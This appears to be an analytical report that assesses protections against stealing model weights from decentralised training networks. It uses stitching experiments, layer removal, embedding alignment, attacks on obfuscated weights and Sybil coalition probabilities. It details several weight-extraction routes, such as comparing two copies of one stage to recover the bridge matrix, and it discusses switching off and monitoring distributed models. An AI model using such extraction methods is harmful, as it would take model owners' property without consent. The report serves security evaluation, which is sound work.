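The designers again used Llama 3.2 1B and treated each of its layers as a separate stage. They scrambled the layers with different transforms, so that no layer fitted the next, and joined them into one model. They did this with Meta's published weights and with weights they had trained from scratch on FineWeb. Both stitched models started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Meta's intact model has a perplexity of roughly 19 on the same kind of text.

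The designers then trained the stitched models on FineWeb and counted the tokens each needed to reach a given perplexity. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised model to the same perplexity. The models are all the same size, so the token counts also measure compute.

| Target perplexity | Tokens the stitched model needed, compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 60% |
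| 17 | About 80% |

The model trained from scratch needed 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 17, so the attacker would need about 16 billion. Twenty billion tokens is roughly compute-optimal for a model with a billion weights, meaning it makes the best use of a limited computing budget.

The designers tried to help the attacker by testing different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The rates ranged from the low values typical of fine-tuning to the high values typical of training a new model. When there were many mismatched boundaries, the best rate was close to the one for training a new model. This suggests that the stitched model had to relearn a great deal and that its old weights gave it only a modest head start.

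Transforms that stretch the activations made the attack slightly harder. For a perplexity of 17, they removed nearly all of the attacker's savings. But the GPT-2 runs show that a network can use only very slight stretching while it trains, and with so little stretching, reaching a perplexity of 20 took about as much effort as it did with rotations. The 60 per cent figure therefore applies to a network that uses the scheme as the designers recommend.

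### How much of the model was mismatched

The result looks well above the ratio of 0.1 that Long and colleagues consider safe. However, it applies to an attacker who has collected all the layers but has no two neighbouring layers that fit together, and few real attackers would be that unlucky.

A network with four stages of eight layers each has 31 boundaries between layers, but only three of those lie between stages. At the other 28, the weights always fit because a single node holds the layers on both sides. If the attacker took stages 1 and 2 at the same time, and stages 3 and 4 together later, only one boundary would be wrong. Repairing that boundary could take far less training than repairing all 31.

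The designers seem to have tried cases with only a few mismatched boundaries, since they report that the best learning rate was then closer to the one for fine-tuning. The results they show are for many mismatched boundaries, and the paper does not include the amount of training the easier cases took. That amount would be a better guide to a network's risk than the 60 per cent figure, because most plans for splitting a large model put several layers in each stage.

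The attack may also be inefficient. The paper describes ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't report any attempt to freeze the stolen stages and train only the matrices that join them. The stages still contain everything they had learned, and only one matrix is missing at each boundary. For Llama 3.2 1B, the 15 bridge matrices between layers have about 63 million numbers in total, or about 5 per cent of the number of weights in the model. Training them might still be difficult, because an error at one boundary affects every later layer. But an attacker would have good reason to try, and success would lower the ratio.

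### Sixty per cent of what

The percentage also depends on how much compute went into the original model. Meta's official description of its model, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, reports training on up to 9 trillion tokens, 450 times the 20 billion in the designers' longest comparison. Meta also started from a larger model with some of its weights removed, and trained the small model to imitate the outputs of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Starting from random weights and training on 20 billion tokens of web text takes much less compute.

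Suppose an attacker trains Meta's stitched weights on 16 billion tokens to repair them and reaches a perplexity of 17. The excludability ratio is 0.8 when calculated against the designers' baseline, but about 0.002 when calculated against Meta's 9 trillion tokens. The first ratio is far above the designers' safety threshold of 0.1 and the second is far below it, even though the attack is the same.

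The low figure counts two models as equivalent if they predict one collection of web pages equally well. This test misses much of what the long training achieved, so the figure does not prove that anyone could recover Meta's model with so little training. The designers' own model reached a perplexity of 17 on FineWeb after 20 billion tokens, better than the Meta model's 19 or so, because it had trained on the same kind of text. That does not make it the better model overall. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on several languages and on computer code as well, while FineWeb is a collection of English text. The stitched model might have kept some of those skills through the repair or lost them all, and the paper reports no tests of them.

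The comparison is fairer for the weights that the designers trained themselves, because the original training and the repair used the same kind of text and the same measure. But those training runs were short, so they don't show whether the work an attacker must do to repair a model grows at the same rate as the original training when a network trains for much longer.

The increase from 60 to 80 per cent is encouraging for the defence. One possible explanation is that the attacker gets a fixed head start from the mismatched weights, worth perhaps 4 billion tokens, which matters less as the target gets harder. The ratio would then approach 1 for a model with long training. But if the pieces retain what they learned and a fixed amount of retraining makes them fit again, the ratio falls as the original training gets longer. Avraham and colleagues trained their 8.6-billion-weight model on 500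 billion tokens. If 16 billion tokens could repair such a model, the ratio would be about 0.03. A larger model might need a longer repair, and no experiment has yet shown which pattern holds.

The designers say that the compute required is beyond even medium-sized coalitions, but this is wrong for the model they tested. Meta reports using 370,000 H100 card-hours to train its 1B model, or about 24 million tokens per card-hour. At that rate, 16 billion tokens take about 660 card-hours, which is less than four days on a server with eight cards. The claim is more plausible for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but it then depends on the percentage staying the same for a model hundreds of times larger.

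### One machine and one team

Long and colleagues ran all their experiments as simulations on a single machine, not in a working network. They left out attacks that use indirect clues, such as how long a node takes to respond. The simulations are good evidence about the arithmetic, since a matrix product is the same on one computer as on fifty, but they don't test how strangers' computers would coordinate the transforms.

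In the public run, the replicas of a stage trained separately and averaged part of their weights in the background every 20 steps. If the weights rotated after the nodes had sent their values but before the average came back, each node would add a correction computed under the old rotation to weights that already had the new one. A node could prevent this by rotating the correction too, but all replicas would have to agree on the exact order of events while machines joined and dropped out. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run.

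Newcomers are harder to handle. In that run, a contributor's machine usually started with an outdated stored copy of its stage and spent 400 steps catching up by taking in averaged weights from the other replicas. In a scrambled network, the old copy would also have the wrong rotation. The simplest way to update it would be to give the newcomer the product of all the transforms since the copy was made, but that product is a bridge matrix, which the scheme is supposed to keep from members. The network would instead have to provide a fresh copy or make the newcomer wait until it had replaced every weight, and either would slow recruitment.

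NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the work of Long and colleagues for its main track in 2025, so independent referees have examined it. The code for the experiments does not appear to be public, and no other team seems to have repeated them. A university laboratory could check the 60 per cent figure and measure the missing cases, those with few mismatched boundaries. The designers used public models, public text and standard training software, and even their longest comparison run would take only about 820 hours on one H100 card at Meta's rate.

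## Independent experiments on partial and disguised weights

No outside team seems to have attacked the designers' scheme directly. But researchers have long taken trained networks apart for other reasons, such as making them smaller, comparing what they have learned or protecting them on customers' devices. Their results give some idea of what an attacker could do with most of a model's stages, or with all of them in versions that don't fit together.

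### Leaving out the missing layers

In the earlier example of an unprotected network with 32 stages, the attacker holds about 28 stages after 200 rounds. If each stage is one layer, the attacker can leave out the missing four and connect the rest. This can work because of skip connections, which make each layer add a correction to the list of numbers it receives. If a missing layer's correction is small, the next layer still gets roughly the input it was trained on.

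Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested the effect of removing layers from language models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. They found the block of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the activations least, removed it and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by training small add-on matrices on 164 million or 328 million tokens of web text. Each experiment could run on one A100 card.

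MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions, measured how much knowledge survived. Scores stayed fairly flat as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing.

| Model family | Share of layers removed when scores collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

Even 20 per cent of a 32-layer model is about six layers, so an attacker who lacks four is below all these limits. Healing also takes little training. The designers' figure of 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion weights implies about 140 billion for one with 7 billion, and the 328 million tokens used for healing are about 0.2 per cent of that.

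Gromov and colleagues chose which layers to remove, but an attacker can't choose which ones are missing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) comes closer to the attacker's position because it also tests removing layers at random. With a quarter of the layers gone, random removal did about as well after healing as two selection methods, which scored 59.6 and 60.5 per cent on a normalised scale. With half gone, the better selection method scored 42.2 per cent and random removal only 20.5. The experimenters used the test questions to decide when to stop healing, which may have slightly inflated all the scores.

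When only a few layers are missing, it therefore matters little which ones they are, with some exceptions. Gromov and colleagues advise against removing the last layer, and they expect the loss of an early layer to do more damage because it affects every layer after it. If four of 32 stages are missing at random, the chance that they include the first or the last is 24 per cent. The first stage also contains the part that takes in words, and the last contains the part that scores the possible next words.

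### A shortened model is not the original

Multiple-choice scores don't show much of the damage. Gromov and colleagues found that the healed models got steadily worse at predicting the next word with each layer removed. Llama 2 70B also lost accuracy on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions as soon as the researchers removed any layers.

The excludability ratio measures the cost of an equivalent model, and a shortened one would probably not qualify. If the original has a perplexity of 17 and the tolerance is half a point, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) can rise by only 0.03. The tiny cost of healing therefore doesn't mean the ratio is tiny. The contributors could still lose money to a thief who sells a slightly worse model for much less, which the ratio does not measure.

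Further healing may not close the gap. Gromov and colleagues also removed the deepest layers except the last. Before healing, these models did much worse than the carefully shortened ones, but afterwards they did nearly as well. They conclude that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model anything new.

To recover what the missing layers did, the attacker has to put new layers in their place and train them while keeping the stolen ones fixed. Long and colleagues describe this attack and say it takes a fraction α of the original training, but they do not measure α.

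Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained the first three and last three layers of a small image classifier, about half of the network, on only 5,000 images. They then froze those layers and trained the rest on the full set of images. The result was within 2 percentage points of the accuracy of a normally trained network. This suggests that new layers can learn to work between frozen ones, even when the frozen ones are not very good. But the new layers were trained on the full set of images, so the experiment does not show that an attacker would save much computation.

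The layers that Gromov and colleagues reconnected had always worked with activations in the same orientation, but when nodes scramble the weights, each boundary gets its own rotation. The layers before and after a gap don't fit together, even if the attacker copied them at the same moment, because the missing stage contained the matrix that turned one rotation into the other. The layer-removal results therefore apply directly only to networks without scrambling.

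### Joining parts of different networks

An attacker with a full but mismatched set of stages needs a matrix at each boundary to turn one stage's output into the input the next stage expects. Researchers use the same kind of matrix in model stitching, which tests whether two separately trained networks have learned similar things. They freeze the lower layers of one network and the upper layers of the other, then train a small connecting layer between them.

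Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of image classifiers that had the same design but started from different random weights. They tried several designs, including a vision transformer, and the error rate rose by at most about 3 percentage points wherever they made the join. The error rate rose sharply when the lower layers had never been trained, especially for joins late in the network, so the connecting layer alone does not explain the small increases between trained networks.

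The attacker's task is in one respect easier than joining two separately trained networks, which have different weights and may have no matrix that joins them perfectly. The attacker is joining two stages of the same finished model, copied at different times, and the bridge matrix joins these exactly.

The attacker may also need to make only a few joins. The earlier model with 8 billion weights and four stages has three boundaries, each with activation lists of 4,096 numbers. Three connecting matrices would contain about 50 million numbers in total, or 0.6 per cent of the number of weights in the model. But Bansal and colleagues made only one join at a time, in image models much smaller than today's language models. With several joins, the attacker has to train each connecting matrix while the others are still inaccurate.

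The designers got their 60 per cent figure after retraining all the weights of their mismatched model. Bansal and colleagues avoided this in their stitching experiments because a fully retrained network can do well however poor the borrowed layers are. In one of their tests, full retraining did not distinguish a trained network from a random one. The designers' test therefore shows how quickly a scrambled model relearns, but gives little evidence of how well its pieces would work with the right connections.

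The same experiments cast doubt on how well ordinary training protects a model. Bansal and colleagues saved a network after 40, 80 and 160 passes through its training images, then joined the lower layers from each version to the upper layers of the 80-pass version. All three combinations worked, and the one with lower layers from the 160-pass version worked best. If language models behave similarly, an attacker could use a small connecting layer to make many outdated pieces usable.

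In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image networks at mismatched layers. Some of these joins still gave high accuracy, even when the two layers came from very different depths. The researchers suspect that the connecting layer sometimes produces activations that happen to give the right answers, rather than recovering those the upper layers expect. That makes stitching a less reliable way to compare networks, though an attacker only needs a connection that works. A shortcut that works for ten kinds of picture may fail for a language model, which selects from tens of thousands of possible next words.

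### Aligning activations from different texts

The designers' main defence against calculating the bridge matrix is that an attacker will rarely see the same input at two chosen times. Research on embeddings suggests the inputs may not have to be the same. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, and search engines use it to find related documents. Each embedding model assigns the numbers in its own way, so lists from different models normally can't be compared.

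Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between such models without any matching pairs. They took embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another, and trained a translator to meet three conditions:

- A separate network cannot distinguish translated lists from real ones.
- Translating a list to the other model and back returns the original.
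- Texts that were close together before translation stay close together.

Researchers tested the translator by giving it an embedding and checking whether its output was closest to the correct match among 8,192 candidates. For models with different underlying designs, it was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.01 per cent for guessing.

The method was unstable, so the researchers trained several translators from different starting points and kept the best. In one pair of models, dropping either the second or the third condition reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero. With 50,000 lists from one of the models, the translator was right 81 per cent of the time, but with 10,000 only 1 per cent of the time.

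*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes a simpler method that uses rotations, the same type of transform that the designers use. It groups each set of embeddings into clusters and compares the distances between the clusters. If three clusters form a long, thin triangle in one set, a triangle of the same shape in the other set probably represents the same topics. The method uses these matches to estimate a rotation, then improves it step by step. It needs 60,000 embeddings instead of the 2 million that Jha and colleagues used, and runs on an ordinary processor. Dar reports that it aligns the models at least as well as their method.

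A node in a network could collect that much data quickly. One of the designers' batches contains 4,096 activation lists, so 15 batches would provide more than 60,000. Random routing makes it unlikely that the attacker will see the same text twice, but it also ensures that the attacker sees a similar mix of texts at both times, which these methods require.

Such translations would still have to become much more accurate to restore a model. Between models with different architectures, the translations that Jha and colleagues produced had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.87 with the correct embeddings, or an angle of roughly 30° to 42°. That is accurate enough to identify a text, but an error of this size would badly distort the input to a layer. Some of the error may be unavoidable because different embedding models are not exact rotations of each other. It could be smaller between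 two versions of a scrambled boundary, which are exact rotations. Activations inside a language model also differ from embeddings in that they represent single tokens in context instead of whole texts, and each activation in Llama 3.2 1B contains almost three times as many numbers as most of the embeddings in these experiments.

Long and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees a scrambled weight matrix has no reason to prefer one rotation over another. This holds if the attacker sees only that one matrix. But an attacker who has run a node also has thousands of activations, whose lengths and angles could help them choose between rotations. Long and colleagues did not test whether the lengths, angles and singular values that survive a rotation are enough to align mismatched stages.

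### Disguised weights on a customer's device

Companies that install a private model on a customer's phone or computer have a similar problem, because the device's owner can read the graphics card's memory. Some systems keep the secrets in a protected area of the main processor and send only disguised weights to the graphics card. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how this works:

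1. The protected area transforms the weights and sends the result to the graphics card.
2. The graphics card does the large matrix multiplications with the disguised weights.
3. The protected area uses its secret to turn the result into the correct output.

Early disguises shuffled the columns of a weight matrix and multiplied each column by a secret number. Wang, Dong and colleagues analysed such schemes in *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security, 2025), which is listed in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI in mobile devices. Their attack, ArrowMatch, compares the disguised columns with those of a public model that resembles the private one. Companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes most weights only slightly.

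Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (5.1, 0.2). The disguise swaps the two columns and multiplies them by 3 and 2, giving (15.3, 0.6) and (6.2, 7.8). Drawn as arrows, the disguised columns point at 2° and 52°, and the public ones at 53° and 0°. Reordering and rescaling the columns doesn't change their directions, so the attacker can easily match each disguised column to its public counterpart.

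The next defence, ArrowCloak, hides the directions by adding a shared secret vector to the columns before it reorders them. But using the same vector everywhere leaves a pattern across the matrix, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports that attackers can use this pattern to break the disguise. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) described the common disguises in a single algebraic form, presented an attack on the whole family, and proposed two new kinds of transform to fix the weaknesses.

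These attacks do not carry over directly to a scrambled network, because the two settings differ in several ways.

| | Disguised weights on a device | Scrambled stages in a network |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants to find | The original weights behind the disguise | The matrices that make working stages fit together |
| Public model for comparison | Often available | Available only if the network fine-tunes or publishes a public model |
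| Type of transform | New order and scale, sometimes with a shared vector | Random rotation |
| Change over time | Stays the same, so the attacker can study it at leisure | Changes at every time step |
| Who knows the secret | The protected area of the processor | The nodes on both sides of a boundary, until they delete it |

A random rotation changes the direction of every row or column it acts on, so comparing individual directions, as ArrowMatch does, would fail. But if the network fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can compare whole matrices. The scrambled weights are then close to VM, where V is the public weight matrix and M is the rotation, so the attacker can estimate M with a standard calculation. A network that trains its own model from scratch and keeps it secret does not have this weakness.

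An older copy of a stage could take the place of the public model. If an attacker copies the same stage of a finished model at two different times, both copies contain the same weights under different rotations. Comparing them gives the rotation between them, which is the bridge matrix, without any activations. In the earlier example with two numbers, this comparison would give the missing 120° directly. Changing the transforms does not prevent this, because the calculation needs only the total rotation between the two copies.

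This would undo much of the extra protection that skip connections are supposed to provide. An attacker could collect neighbouring stages in pairs at different times, as long as each pair shares a stage with the next, and use the shared stages to join the pairs. Partial incompatibility already allows roughly this, and the designers' formulas show how much weaker that protection is against a long attack.

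The attacker would still have to reach every stage, which is slow if nodes stay on the same one. The calculation would be nearly exact for a finished model, but it gives only an estimate during training because the weights change between the first copy and the second. Long and colleagues do not discuss comparing copies of the same stage. A test would need only a public model and a single computer.

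## What running networks show about pieces, identities and control

An attacker has a reason to collect a model stage by stage only if the model's operator splits it up and keeps the weights private. Several groups have trained large models over the internet, but most of the largest models fail at least one of these conditions.

### Networks with nothing to steal

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which every peer held all 72 billion weights and trained them on its own share of the text. Anyone could join without approval, but each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre cards. Renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Lidin's group published the weights under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use them.

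A cheat could still gain from false names, because the network rewarded its peers. A validator measured how much each peer's proposed change improved the model's predictions, and used the best changes. It also tested whether the change helped more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. A peer that failed this test got a negative score, which discouraged people from copying others' work. The validator could run these tests because it had the whole model. A network that hides the weights would have to either give the validator a full copy or send every test through the pipeline.

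Two earlier models, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion weights and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, came from networks that admitted only approved participants. Their weights are also public.

Petals split models into pieces and ran them on volunteers' computers. Long and colleagues cite speeds of up to six tokens per second for a model with 70 billion weights, and note that Petals has no mechanism to prevent model extraction. It had little need for one, because volunteers used it to run public models such as BLOOM.

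### Networks that split the model

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public training runs: Node0-7.5B in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and Pluralis-13B in September 2026. Another company, Macrocosmos, split Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion weights, across rented machines.

| Network | What one member received | Who could join | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience | The whole model | Approved participants | Yes |
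| Covenant-72B | The whole model | Anyone with eight B200 cards | Yes |
| Node0-7.5B | One stage | Anyone the operator's software admitted | Unclear |
| Pluralis-8B | One of the five middle stages, out of seven | Anyone whose machine passed the checks, about 60 at a time | Unclear |
| Pluralis-13B | One stage | Outside contributors | Unclear |
| Orion-100B | One of 16 stages | No outsiders | Unclear |

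More than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part in Node0-7.5B. According to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a program called the authorizer controlled who could join, and a weak form of verification checked whether each machine was running the right code. A new member then downloaded its stage from a machine that already had it. Each layer took up 2.4 gigabytes, including the optimiser's stored values, so the layers of a 32-layer model would total about 77 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop.

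This kind of code check protects training from tampering, but a machine's owner can copy the weights without changing the code.

None of these networks appears to have used transforms that change over time. Pluralis' list of the research behind its system does not include Unextractable Protocol Models, and the settings for Pluralis-8B specify the AdamW optimiser, which does not work with the transforms.

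The design of Pluralis-8B would also have weakened the scheme, because programs called trainers chose the text, sent it through the stages and relayed the activations from each stage to the next. Anyone who ran a trainer could therefore send the same text twice and record the activations at every boundary, which is what an attacker needs to calculate the bridge matrices of a finished model. In Pluralis-13B, the machines passed activations directly to each other, so a trainer would no longer see all of them.

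### How much of Pluralis-8B an outsider could collect

To join Pluralis-8B, a machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The authorizer also had checks for whether other members could reach the machine, whether its owner had authenticated and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the software. Avraham and colleagues counted 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses. The authorizer accepted 695 of these requests, from 208 addresses.

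An address does not necessarily represent one person. The run had 330 contributor nodes, so some addresses must have had more than one node. Either a university laboratory with several machines or a Sybil attacker would produce this pattern.

The authorizer sent each newcomer to a middle stage that was short of machines. Contributors could download the weights while still in the queue, so they could have a copy of a stage before doing any work for the network.

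Someone who leaves and comes back later gets one of the five middle stages almost at random. Collecting all five takes about 11 placements on average. The chance of having all five is 12 per cent after six placements and 52 per cent after ten. Of the 208 admitted addresses, 106 came back later. If the other 102 joined only once, the returning ones averaged 5.6 placements each. Some ordinary contributors have therefore probably received all five middle stages without trying to.

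But their copies would have come from different points in training. Successful applicants typically waited 5.8 hours, so 11 placements would take almost three days of waiting, during which the model went through more than 4,000 training steps. Pluralis also stopped the run after 60,000 steps of a schedule designed for 154,900. The learning rate was still above 60 per cent of its peak, so the weights had not settled as they normally do by the end of training.

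Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own machines, so outsiders never received them. These stages contain 12 of the model's 32 layers, as well as the parts that take in words and score the possible next ones. Gromov and colleagues could remove a similar share of the layers from some models, but not from both ends. A thief with only the 20 middle layers would have to train replacements for both ends, and nobody has measured how much training that would take.

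This is probably the strongest protection that any of these networks had, and it needs no cryptography. Pluralis kept the two ends on stable, well-connected cloud machines to keep the pipeline running smoothly, so the secrecy seems to be a side effect. This arrangement also means contributors have to trust the operator.

Pluralis ran at least four machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage. It therefore had the full weights, although Avraham and colleagues write in their abstract that no single party ever does. Their statement was true of the contributors, so only Pluralis could have used the model without paying them. Transforms would not have prevented this, because the company could save all the stages at the same time.

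### Sixteen machines in Orion's layout

Orion-100B had 90 layers split into 16 stages, with three replicas of each stage. Its 48 A100 cards were in five data centres in the United States. Cruz says it is the largest training run of its kind over the open internet that his team knows of. Macrocosmos rented all the machines and plans to admit outsiders in a later phase.

The run lasted about two days and processed 1.1 billion tokens before the company stopped it to save money. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it used about a fiftieth of Pluralis-8B's computation. The weights were therefore hardly worth stealing, but the layout is small enough to test the probability formula against an exact count.

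Suppose that outsiders run the 48 machines and a coalition owns 16 of them, the smallest number that can cover 16 stages. The network assigns every machine to a slot once, at random. The coalition gets the whole model only if each of its machines lands in a different stage. Every stage has three slots, so 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, of the possible sets of 16 slots cover the model. The number of ways to choose 16 slots from 48 is about 2.25 trillion, so the chance is

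3¹⁶ ÷ C(48, 16) ≈ 0.00002

or one in 52,000. The general formula, with p = 1/3 and R = 3, gives

[1 − (1 − 1/3)³]¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

which is about 190 times as high. The formula treats each slot as a separate draw that the coalition has a one-in-three chance of winning. It then wins 16 slots on average, but sometimes 12 and sometimes 22. With 22 slots, it can have six duplicates and still cover all the stages. More than nine-tenths of the 0.4 per cent comes from cases in which the coalition wins 20 slots or more, and a coalition with 16 machines can never do that.

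| Coalition's machines, out of 48 | Exact chance | Chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 24 | 7.3% | 12% |
| 32 | 56% | 55% |

In a small network where every machine has a slot, the formula greatly overstates a minimal coalition's chance of success. But the exact chance rises steeply as the coalition grows, and a coalition with 20 machines is over 300 times as likely to succeed as one with 16.

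If 48 machines are in five data centres, the two largest centres must hold at least 20 of them. Two hosting companies could therefore have enough machines to cover Orion's stages without using any false identities, although whether they covered every stage would depend on which stages their machines ran.

The exact chance also applies to only one assignment. If the model is finished and has no transforms, the coalition can keep its files and wait for the network to reassign the machines. With 16 machines, the chance of collecting every stage rises to 20 per cent after two assignments, 67 per cent after three and 97 per cent after five.

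A patient attacker could also see all 16 stages with a single rented card, over about 54 random placements. At one placement every two hours and Cruz's price of $1.25 an hour, this would cost about $135. This assumes that the attacker always gets a new slot straight away, which a queue like the one for Pluralis-8B would prevent.

### Why a lack of reported thefts proves little

The attacks that operators describe are attempts at disruption, not theft. Macrocosmos opened an earlier version of its network to the public in June 2025 and planned a model of 15 billion weights in five stages. Cruz writes that the network broke down almost immediately, partly because of overload and partly because of adversarial attacks, which he does not describe. The company then spent most of a year on a much smaller test model. Open networks clearly attract attackers, but someone who wants to collect a model's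 stages needs a working network.

A lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that none had happened. Copying leaves no trace, and someone who repeatedly leaves and rejoins doesn't stand out when half of the admitted addresses do the same. A theft might be discovered only if the thief published the model or sold access to it.

Attackers have also had little to gain so far. Nobody needs to steal Covenant-72B, and Orion-100B had barely started training. Pluralis-8B had more training, but Avraham and colleagues were trying to show that their system worked, not to build a leading model. A network that earned money from a valuable private model would be a much better test, but none of these runs involved such a network.

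### Who held the computing power

A copy of the Pluralis-8B dashboard from 19 May 2026, a public page that Avraham and colleagues link to, attributes 92 per cent of the run's computing power to Pluralis and 8 per cent to contributors. Pluralis had started the run with its own machines only five days earlier, and the main wave of contributors, with 107 arrivals, came the next day. The percentages also reflect the cards' theoretical capacity, not the work they did.

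The split appears to have been more even later in the run. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the Pluralis machines in the first and last stages could each perform about 500 trillion operations per second. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 56 per cent of the total computing power and contributors about 44 per cent. The 92 per cent is therefore not a reliable figure for Pluralis' share of the whole run.

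Because Pluralis had machines in every stage, it could have assembled the model even if it had supplied only a tenth of the computing power. It also ran the authorizer, and only its machines averaged the weights of the replicas. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and depended on particular Pluralis nodes, and they describe a network with no central control as a goal.

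### Inspecting a model and switching it off

Pluralis could inspect Pluralis-8B because it had all the stages. It could also have stopped the run by switching off its machines in the first or last stage, or by no longer renewing the short-lived credentials that members used to identify themselves to each other. The worry about a model that nobody can inspect or switch off therefore applies to the networks these companies hope to build, rather than to this run. The "No-Off Problem" in the title of Long's 2024 paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, is the inability to switch off such a model.

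Publishing a model's weights, as was done with Covenant-72B, lets anyone examine them, but nobody can then recall the copies. If a model exists only in pieces on many people's machines, outsiders cannot examine the weights, but it may be easier to stop than a published one. The pipeline needs every stage, so the model stops working when all the replicas of any one stage are offline. In Orion's layout, that would mean taking three machines offline. If nobody had kept a copy of that stage, the network would have to train a new one. An authority would first have to find the right machines, though, and a large network might have 50 replicas of each stage in different countries.

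Pluralis wants its system to survive some interventions of this kind. A May 2026 version of its *Overview* says that if a jurisdiction revoked contracts for cloud graphics cards at short notice, training should slow down instead of stopping. The same page lists, as future work, protection against members who want to disrupt training.

How much this matters depends on how powerful such models become. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models of the time. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on this gap, because governments can find a few huge data centres much more easily than thousands of scattered machines. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading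 models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these networks can attract enough machines for that to happen this decade. Smaller models could still escape rules that governments enforce through data centres.

Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. They also want the network to keep testing the model and logging the results, so that outsiders can check its safety. Such tests could reveal dangerous answers to the questions the testers ask, but they are less likely to reveal harmful behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to test. This is one reason safety researchers want to examine a model's internals.

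Nodes could still run some internal checks. A node can read the activations in its own stage and look for patterns that indicate, for example, a dangerous request. Each transform would change the patterns at the stage boundary, but the node receives the transform and could use it to adjust its detector before deleting the transform. An outside inspector would have to trust the nodes to run these checks and report the results honestly.

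Enforcing the rules is harder, and Long and colleagues do not explain how the group would do it. If its members vote, someone with many identities can outvote the rest and keep a harmful model running. Giving every participant one vote would require the reliable identity checks that open networks lack. If votes depend on computing power, whoever owns the most machines decides, and in Pluralis-8B that was probably Pluralis.
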